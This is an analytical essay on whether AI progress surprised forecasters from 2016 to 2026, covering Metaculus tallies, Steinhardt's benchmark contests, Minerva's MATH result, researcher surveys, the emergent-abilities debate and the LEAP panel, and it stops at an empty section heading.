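Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a 2022 essay contest entry, shows how hard it is to turn such records into a tally. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, had posted a list of things that used to be very difficult for AI. The essay checks the list against Metaculus users' forecasts and adds some tasks that AI could not yet do.

| Field | Surprise? | Reason |
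|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | No | The question came too late |
| Image generation | "Kinda" | The date of a related event moved closer |
| StarCraft | Yes | The win came before the predicted date |
| Poker | No | Forecasters had been near 50% |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | No | The contest was cancelled, but forecasters had expected progress |
| Montezuma's Revenge (a video game) | Probably not | AI had not met the conditions by the predicted date |
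| Physical tasks | Not yet known | Still open |
| School tests | Not yet known | Still open |
| Programming | Yes | It came before the predicted date |

The table's "no" for protein folding is misleading. Metaculus users reportedly got the question after AI had already made its big advance, so they could not record a surprise. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had been following the field closely, was shocked by AlphaFold 2. A "no" in the table may only mean that forecasters were not asked before the advance happened.

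The author had no direct forecast for image generation, so he or she used a related one as a proxy. Metaculus users had predicted when the Japanese comics magazine Shonen Jump would publish work credited to an AI, which depends on the magazine's policies as well as on the technology. The predicted date was getting closer, which the author took as a sign of surprise. The author called this proxy "extremely simplistic" and admitted that it could be fundamentally wrong.

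The proxy has two problems. Every fixed date gets closer as time passes, so only a move to an earlier calendar date can indicate surprise. Dates should also often move later when nothing happens. If forecasters think AI has about a 9% chance of completely mastering StarCraft each month, the median wait is always about seven months, and every month without success pushes the date back by a month. This could explain why mastery always seemed to be seven months away, which puzzled the author. Something similar may have happened with a question about "weakly general" AI. Its median date was 22 months away in October 2025 and, according to Metaculus, 24 months away in June 2026.

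The author judged programming a clear "yes" because AI had learned to write code even sooner than forecasters predicted. The author gave no figure for how much sooner, and acknowledged that OpenAI's Codex rarely produced working code for harder tasks.

Montezuma's Revenge is a surprise in the other direction, because progress was slower than predicted. Two and a half years after the predicted date, the best program still hadn't explored every room and needed 1.2 billion frames of play, 24 times the number the question allowed. The author wrote that "in a sense" people should be surprised by this, but entered "probably not" in the tally. The predicted date was further off than the one for StarCraft.

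The Metaculus essay warns readers not to conclude that forecasters were surprised a third of the time, since nobody had set a threshold for surprise in advance. It also notes that calibrated forecasters should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. But it still treats the early results as a reason to prepare for sudden advances, on the grounds that forecasters were caught off guard at all. Calibrated forecasters are sometimes caught off guard too, so this is weak evidence that their forecasts of progress were too slow.

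### What distorts a tally

A deadline can make a near miss look the same as a complete failure. In 2016 Metaculus users forecast whether AI would beat several strong poker players at once by a certain date. The answer was no, and Pluribus succeeded two years after the deadline. The surprisal would have been the same if AI had succeeded a day after the deadline or never. Prieto checked the biggest misses in the AI tournament for this problem and judged that none was a near miss. When forecasters were too optimistic, the result was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

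Whether a result is surprising can also depend on how unclear rules are read. After GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a tool for running code, a reader of Steinhardt's article asked whether this counted. Someone involved in designing the questions replied that they had assumed no calculators but admitted that the text on Metaculus might not say so. The best score under the stricter rule had been 69.6%.

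Even a numerical result can change after people have scored forecasts against it. Epoch AI first reported a best 2025 score of 66.3% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error. In the same survey, forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI then dropped the category, so that forecast could not be scored.

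People also pay more attention to things that have happened than to things that haven't. Dillon found that seven of 41 date questions had been resolved, and that in six of those the event had happened early. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI was moving faster than expected. Most of the 41 questions were about the distant future, so the first to be resolved were bound to be mainly those where the event happened early.

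Dillon therefore also checked the questions that were still open. Forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by then. Only two had happened, though perhaps a third should have counted. This suggests that AI was, if anything, moving slower than expected. The person who had written many of the overdue questions promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

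Several surprises may have the same cause. A single new model can raise the scores on five benchmarks at once, and forecasters who failed to foresee it will be wrong about all five. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten benchmarks. The chance that all ten results fall outside their intervals is about one in ten million if the results are independent, but one in five if they always rise and fall together. Metaculus gives less weight to closely related questions in its tournaments for this reason, but most informal tallies count each one in full.

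## Did language models take experts by surprise between 2020 and 2023?

Between 2020 and 2023, language models improved at mathematics, exams and writing much faster than most forecasters expected. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, which lets it answer questions, write essays or produce computer code. The best score by a language model on a set of contest mathematics problems rose from about 7% at the start of 2021 to about 70% by the middle of 2023. Over the same period, forecasters overestimated progress in robotics, game-playing programs and some other parts of AI.

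### The 2021 forecasting contest

The clearest record comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two, MATH and MMLU, test language models. The other two test computer vision. One requires a program to recognise what is happening in short videos, and the other requires it to recognise pictures altered to fool it.

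| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Both language results, on MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four results were independent, calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. But the same advances in language models can raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so two misses were more likely than that.

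The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result came almost three years ahead of their forecast. Progress on altered pictures was slower than they expected, which worried Steinhardt because that benchmark measures how reliable a program is.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did. When he saw their predictions in 2021, he wrote that he was not sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Planned Obsolescence's 2023 essay *Language models surprised us* quotes this remark, which is valuable because he made it before the result. He also believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, though he had no recorded forecasts from other researchers to confirm this. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond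 what AI could do.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000 for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person for each question. Steinhardt could check whether better-paid forecasters would have done better, because he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The MATH result in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

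One reader later argued that the forecasts should have been much wider, because researchers had tried so few models on MATH. On LAMBADA, another language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader acknowledged making this argument with hindsight, but a forecaster in 2021 could have looked up how quickly scores usually rise on a new benchmark.

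Descriptions of MATH may also have misled forecasters. Its creators reported that computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%, which made the problems sound very hard. But the students had one hour for 20 problems and had to do all the calculations by hand. A commenter on the essay in Planned Obsolescence downloaded the problems and concluded that many, perhaps most, were routine.

### The paper that came a day before the deadline

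Almost the whole jump on MATH came from one paper. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented Google's model Minerva on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. The best previously published result was 6.9%, the same as when the benchmark came out. If the paper had appeared two days later, the official result would have been about six points below the forecast, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic.

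Even then, AI would have exceeded the forecast for MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested a model that OpenAI had already made available to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had published a comparable score for it before. The paper's timing therefore determined whether the surprise was on record in June 2022, but the forecasters had underestimated the models either way.

Google's researchers started with three versions of PaLM, a general language model, that differed in their number of parameters. They trained all three further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from scientific papers and from web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which earlier efforts to collect text from the web had often thrown away. They then showed the model four problems with worked solutions, so that it would write out its reasoning before giving an answer.

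Finally, the researchers had the model solve each problem many times and took its most common answer. This works because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
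| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added about 25 percentage points and voting added about 17. Size mattered less, since the smallest Minerva, with one attempt per problem, beat both a PaLM model about 60 times larger and the forecast of 12.7%.

MATH's creators had warned that bigger models alone would make little progress and that new methods would be needed. They were right, but the new methods arrived within 18 months. Google's researchers cite papers from 2022 for voting and for including worked solutions in the prompt, so the forecasters of August 2021 could not have read them. They could only have allowed for the chance that someone would find such simple improvements.

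Models beat the MMLU forecast months early, so the result did not depend on a last-minute paper. In December 2021, within four months of the contest, DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0%, already above the forecast for June 2022. Anyone following the benchmark could see that the forecast was too low. Gopher's successor, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022.

### Better forecasts for 2023

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how Steinhardt and his students spent an hour in July 2022 forecasting benchmark scores for June 2023. Scores on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out. At that rate, they would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on benchmarks usually slows after a big early gain, so Steinhardt guessed that it would be 60% as fast as before, which gave a forecast of 71%.

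He also listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better method of choosing among its answers. He thought these would add about 21 points, which again gave 71%. To estimate the chance that nobody would make any progress, he counted six major language-model papers since the beginning of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is 18%. He combined this with a similar estimate for mathematics papers to get a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because Metaculus users were more optimistic.

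His median forecast for MMLU was 82%. Chinchilla was better at most subjects but Minerva was better at science and mathematics, and he calculated that a model with the strengths of both would already score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for the following year was only 72.5%, which he said at the time seemed too low.

The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of GPT-4. Neither was surprising given Steinhardt's forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged that Metaculus users had done slightly better than he had and Hypermind's forecasters had done worst. The MMLU result was far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range for the second year running.

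Steinhardt had also correctly predicted most of the causes of progress, though he forgot that larger models usually learn from more data too. He made only two forecasts, so they are limited evidence of his skill. He thought AI experts in general had done better than a year earlier because they were now making formal forecasts with small rewards for accuracy, whereas his earlier impression of their views had come from hallway conversations. But experts who choose to record a forecast may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

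One participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. OpenAI's announcement of the result did not surprise people who already knew it.

### The researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022

The contests covered only test scores, but AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers when AI would be able to do things like fold laundry or write an essay for a high-school history class. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years.

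These forecasts were fairly good. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected nine milestones to be reached by February 2023, and judged that ten had been. He was unsure about many of them, and his 90% interval for the true number ran from 7 to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29).

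The researchers also had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31. But he found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and computer code, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors partly cancelled out, so the forecasts were good on average even though progress in language surprised the researchers.

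AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, with 738 respondents. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Alexander compared the two surveys, and the table shows the median dates he used for some of the milestones.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When Alexander counts it as reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
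| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

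By his count, the 2016 researchers expected six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 researchers expected all nine milestones reached by 2023 to come later than they did, and had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

Three of those nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that this would take until 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the survey asked only about things not yet done, but that would not explain their answers on the five milestones that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT had reached. Respondents expected these to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed.

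Strictly, even three months was too long, because the survey asked about feasibility within a year. If ChatGPT could do these things in November 2022, they were already feasible that summer, and the right answer would have been "zero years".

The later group did worse despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that researchers were mostly expressing how hard a task sounded, so one that sounded moderately hard got an answer of five to ten years in either survey. In 2016 that happened to be about right, but by 2022 some of these tasks were months away or already done. Between the surveys, the forecast dates moved by a median of three years. They would have moved by six if researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if researchers had stuck to the same calendar dates.

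This explanation fits another of his findings. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to manage tasks barely correlated with the actual order, at about 0.1 to 0.2. The explanation also means the 2016 group may have been partly lucky. Many respondents worked on subjects such as computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about when a machine would write a history essay.

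Whether the essay milestone came earlier than experts expected depends heavily on the scoring. Alexander used the median answer to one version of the question, 2023, and counted the forecast as exactly right. Grace and colleagues combined both versions and got 2026, so the same event would be three years early. Levermore thought in early 2023 that AI had not yet reached the milestone, because he could find no ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks. One history teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less.

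Researchers changed their answers after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 survey and another in October 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared with the 2016 survey, researchers still gave later dates than the 2016 group had. The 2016 dates were sometimes too early, as with laundry, so the later dates were partly a sensible correction.

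### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasts on Metaculus provide less evidence of surprise than the Hypermind contest. Charles Dillon's 2021 study suggests that Metaculus users had expected AI to progress faster than it did, though Prieto considers the evidence for this bias weak and inconclusive. Dillon's study also ended in July 2021, before any of the Hypermind contest's results.

Prieto's own study also covers later years, using 111 questions that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned in 2019. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, as on Hypermind, but overestimated computing power and the number of new papers, so the errors cancelled out.

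These errors may be connected. If computing power and papers, which are inputs to AI progress, grew more slowly than forecasters expected while benchmark scores rose faster, then forecasters underestimated how much researchers could achieve with what they had. Minerva is an example, since its gains came mostly from better data and voting. This is only one possible reading, because the tournament's questions covered many different benchmarks and measures of computing power.

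Metaculus users seem to have found AI harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites figures from Vasco Grilo, who compared the users' forecasts with a simple rule that predicts events from how often they have happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on 1,373 questions of all kinds, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may also have been harder, or fewer users may have known the subject well.

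The strong evidence that AI surprised experts in these years concerns language models, and it is strongest for mathematics and answering questions. It is too broad to say this of AI in general, because a person who followed robots and game-playing programs could reasonably have been disappointed.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Journalists called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and "astounding", but some researchers saw little new in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said its underlying techniques were not particularly innovative and that several other companies had very similar technology, as ZDNET reported in *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* (2023). He worked for a competitor, but much of what he said was easy to confirm. OpenAI had built ChatGPT from a model in its existing GPT-3.5 series and trained it to follow instructions with a method it had described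 in a paper earlier in 2022.

OpenAI's own staff were also surprised, though by how people reacted to ChatGPT. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023), members of the team say they had not expected it to become so popular. They were puzzled partly because most of the technology was not new. They had put a language model on a free web page where anyone could type a question, and had made it better at giving the kind of answer people wanted.

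A person can therefore be surprised by ChatGPT as a product without being surprised by what language models can do. Most people had never used a good language model, so they saw several years of progress at once. Researchers who had been using GPT-3 since 2020 had already seen much of that progress. For them, the news was how many people wanted to use ChatGPT, and none of the surveys or contests described here had asked for a forecast of that.

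However, the capability surprised many experts too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap" made by systems like ChatGPT. This is compatible with LeCun's remark, because a model can use familiar methods and still work much better than researchers expected, as happened with AlphaGo.

Douglas Hofstadter, who had changed his mind about chess in the 1990s, was more shaken. He had thought anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and in 2023 he said the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Planned Obsolescence quotes both men. Its author, who awarded grants for AI research, adds that many academics told her privately that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised them, even though they had already used the free version of ChatGPT.

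These are recollections, and the author was collecting examples of surprise. She does not mention anyone who had expected GPT-4 to be about as good as it was. The 2022 survey is better evidence because the researchers answered it before ChatGPT appeared and the questions were about capability. It shows that AI researchers in general expected slower progress in answering questions and explaining things, but not what the much smaller group working on large language models expected, including the people at OpenAI who were about to release ChatGPT.

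### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Researchers who build language models can predict a model's loss quite well. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next, which is lower when the model gave those tokens higher probabilities. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. In one of their formulas, loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power, used as efficiently as possible. Ten times as much computing power then lowers the loss by about 11%, and 100 times as much by about 21%.

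Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that this regularity is misleading. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small fall in it can hide a big change in a particular ability. Their best-known example is three-digit addition, where nobody would have predicted the largest model's score from those of the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

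Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples, from programming and MMLU. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, versions of Gopher with up to seven billion parameters scored at most about 30%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Their thesis explains how a company can be confident that a larger model is worth paying for and still not know what the model will be able to do.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But the report described other abilities as hard to predict, such as judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

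### Are the sudden jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model earns a point only if it gets all five right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*^5. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a smooth improvement in the model can look like a sudden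 jump.

To test this, they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct choice first.

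This explains many jumps well, but they were still surprising. A person who uses a model to add numbers needs the whole answer to be right, and a forecaster trying to predict the exact-match score would still have been wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues offer forecasters a better method, which is to measure something that changes gradually, such as accuracy per digit, and calculate the final score from it, but this only helps if someone has measured the right thing beforehand.

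Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss rather than their size. On some tasks, including MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. These jumps remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit.

The argument was still unsettled in 2025. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. In the same year, Rosie Zhao and her colleagues trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks a model tended either to learn the skill or to fail, and larger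 models had a better chance of learning it. A researcher who trains only one model of each size, as companies usually do with their largest ones, may therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success has been rising gradually.

Most of the 2022 jump on MATH came from changes in method rather than model size. PaLM's scores rose gradually with size, from 1.5% to 8.8%. The big increase came with Minerva, for which Google's researchers trained the PaLM models on new data and took the most common answer from many attempts. Even a perfect theory of how abilities grow with size would not have predicted this result, because a forecaster would also have needed to know what the researchers would try next.

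Kaplan's formula has a similar limit, because it relates loss to computing power for a given method, not to the date. Forecasters usually have to predict what AI will do by a certain year, so they also have to guess how much computing power developers will use by then and whether researchers will find better training methods.

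## How wrong were the forecasts for 2025 and 2026?

Most recorded forecasts of AI test scores and AI companies' revenue for 2025 and 2026 were too low. Superforecasters and the general public, who had expected the least, were furthest off. A smaller number of forecasts were too high, including those in the well-known scenario *AI 2027* and those made by the heads of several AI companies. Most forecasters expected little change in employment and economic growth, and so far they have been right.

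### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

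| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Both groups had thought this was the least likely of the four results. The averages cover only these four, all of which came from progress in language models.

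Domain experts gave the AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Climate technology may help to explain this, because experts were further off than superforecasters there. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts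 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI results therefore don't show that experts are better forecasters in general.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving figures or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

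Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

### Forecasts made for 2025

The 421 people in AI Digest's survey forecast AI test scores much more accurately, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and were unusually interested in AI. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

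| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
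| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck, because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

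Some of the other errors came from inaccurate starting figures. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, as AI Digest admitted in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. On SWE-bench, some forecasters started from the 72% that OpenAI had reported for o3. AI Digest did not count that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. It put the best valid score that December at 62%, and the ten-point difference may be one reason the forecast was seven points too high.

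Revenue is harder to explain this way. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true one for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. These forecasters were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, and they still expected only about half the revenue that came in.

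Forecasters in the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the forecast was only 30%. Epoch AI counts that rating as having risen too, but this was a judgement call because OpenAI had replaced its rating system during the year. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could invent a truly new weapon, but a model could also get the higher rating by giving useful help to people with basic training.

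People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than people who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The second group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

### What the expert panel expected

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the same questions.

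LEAP's clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a name used for different sets of problems. The original set had three levels of difficulty, now called Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 in the summer of 2025. AI Digest's survey and LEAP both asked about Tiers 1–3. The results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported 24% for o3, but Epoch AI's highest measured score for it was about 19%. This probably explains why LEAP told its panelists that the best score was 19% half a year after OpenAI's announcement.

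The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

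| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Experts 75% and public 50% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and public 3 by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
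| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. By the time *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported their forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the score that the median expert expected for 2030.

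This miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. The experts' 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and their forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differed by about three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented on the article that four models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The benchmark's makers keep changing the problems, so that score and GPT-5.2's may come from different sets.

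In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete in December. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours. During the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that this was already close to what both groups expected for December. The same survey asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, so superforecasters are no longer always the more cautious group.

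### Todd's two errors

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, published his review in October 2026. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. He scored five of his formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and it passed both figures a year early. He also checked forecasts about unsolved mathematics, where almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

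Todd blames two errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether AI would keep up the faster progress it had made since 2024 or return to the older, slower trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between them. Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task that models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has since grown about tenfold a year. A task length of one hour would grow to nine hours after two years on the old trend and 100 hours on the new one. A forecaster who assumed a rate in between, such as 5.5-fold, would expect 30 hours.

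A forecaster who thought both trends equally likely could reasonably choose the middle, but needed an interval wide enough to include both trends, because the result was always going to be closer to one of them than to the middle. Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

His other error was to extrapolate on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A linear forecast would put it at 10% after another year and a half, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. Scores usually level off near the top, so this error matters most when a benchmark is new and scores are low.

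A logarithmic scale can help people predict the next score, but not how much more capable the next model will be. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can only rank models. A small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any. An unexpectedly high score therefore shows that the forecast of the score was too low, but not how far the forecaster misjudged AI's abilities.

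By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both errors, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. For example, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. Most panelists expected tasks about half that long. In October his forecast seemed on track.

### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

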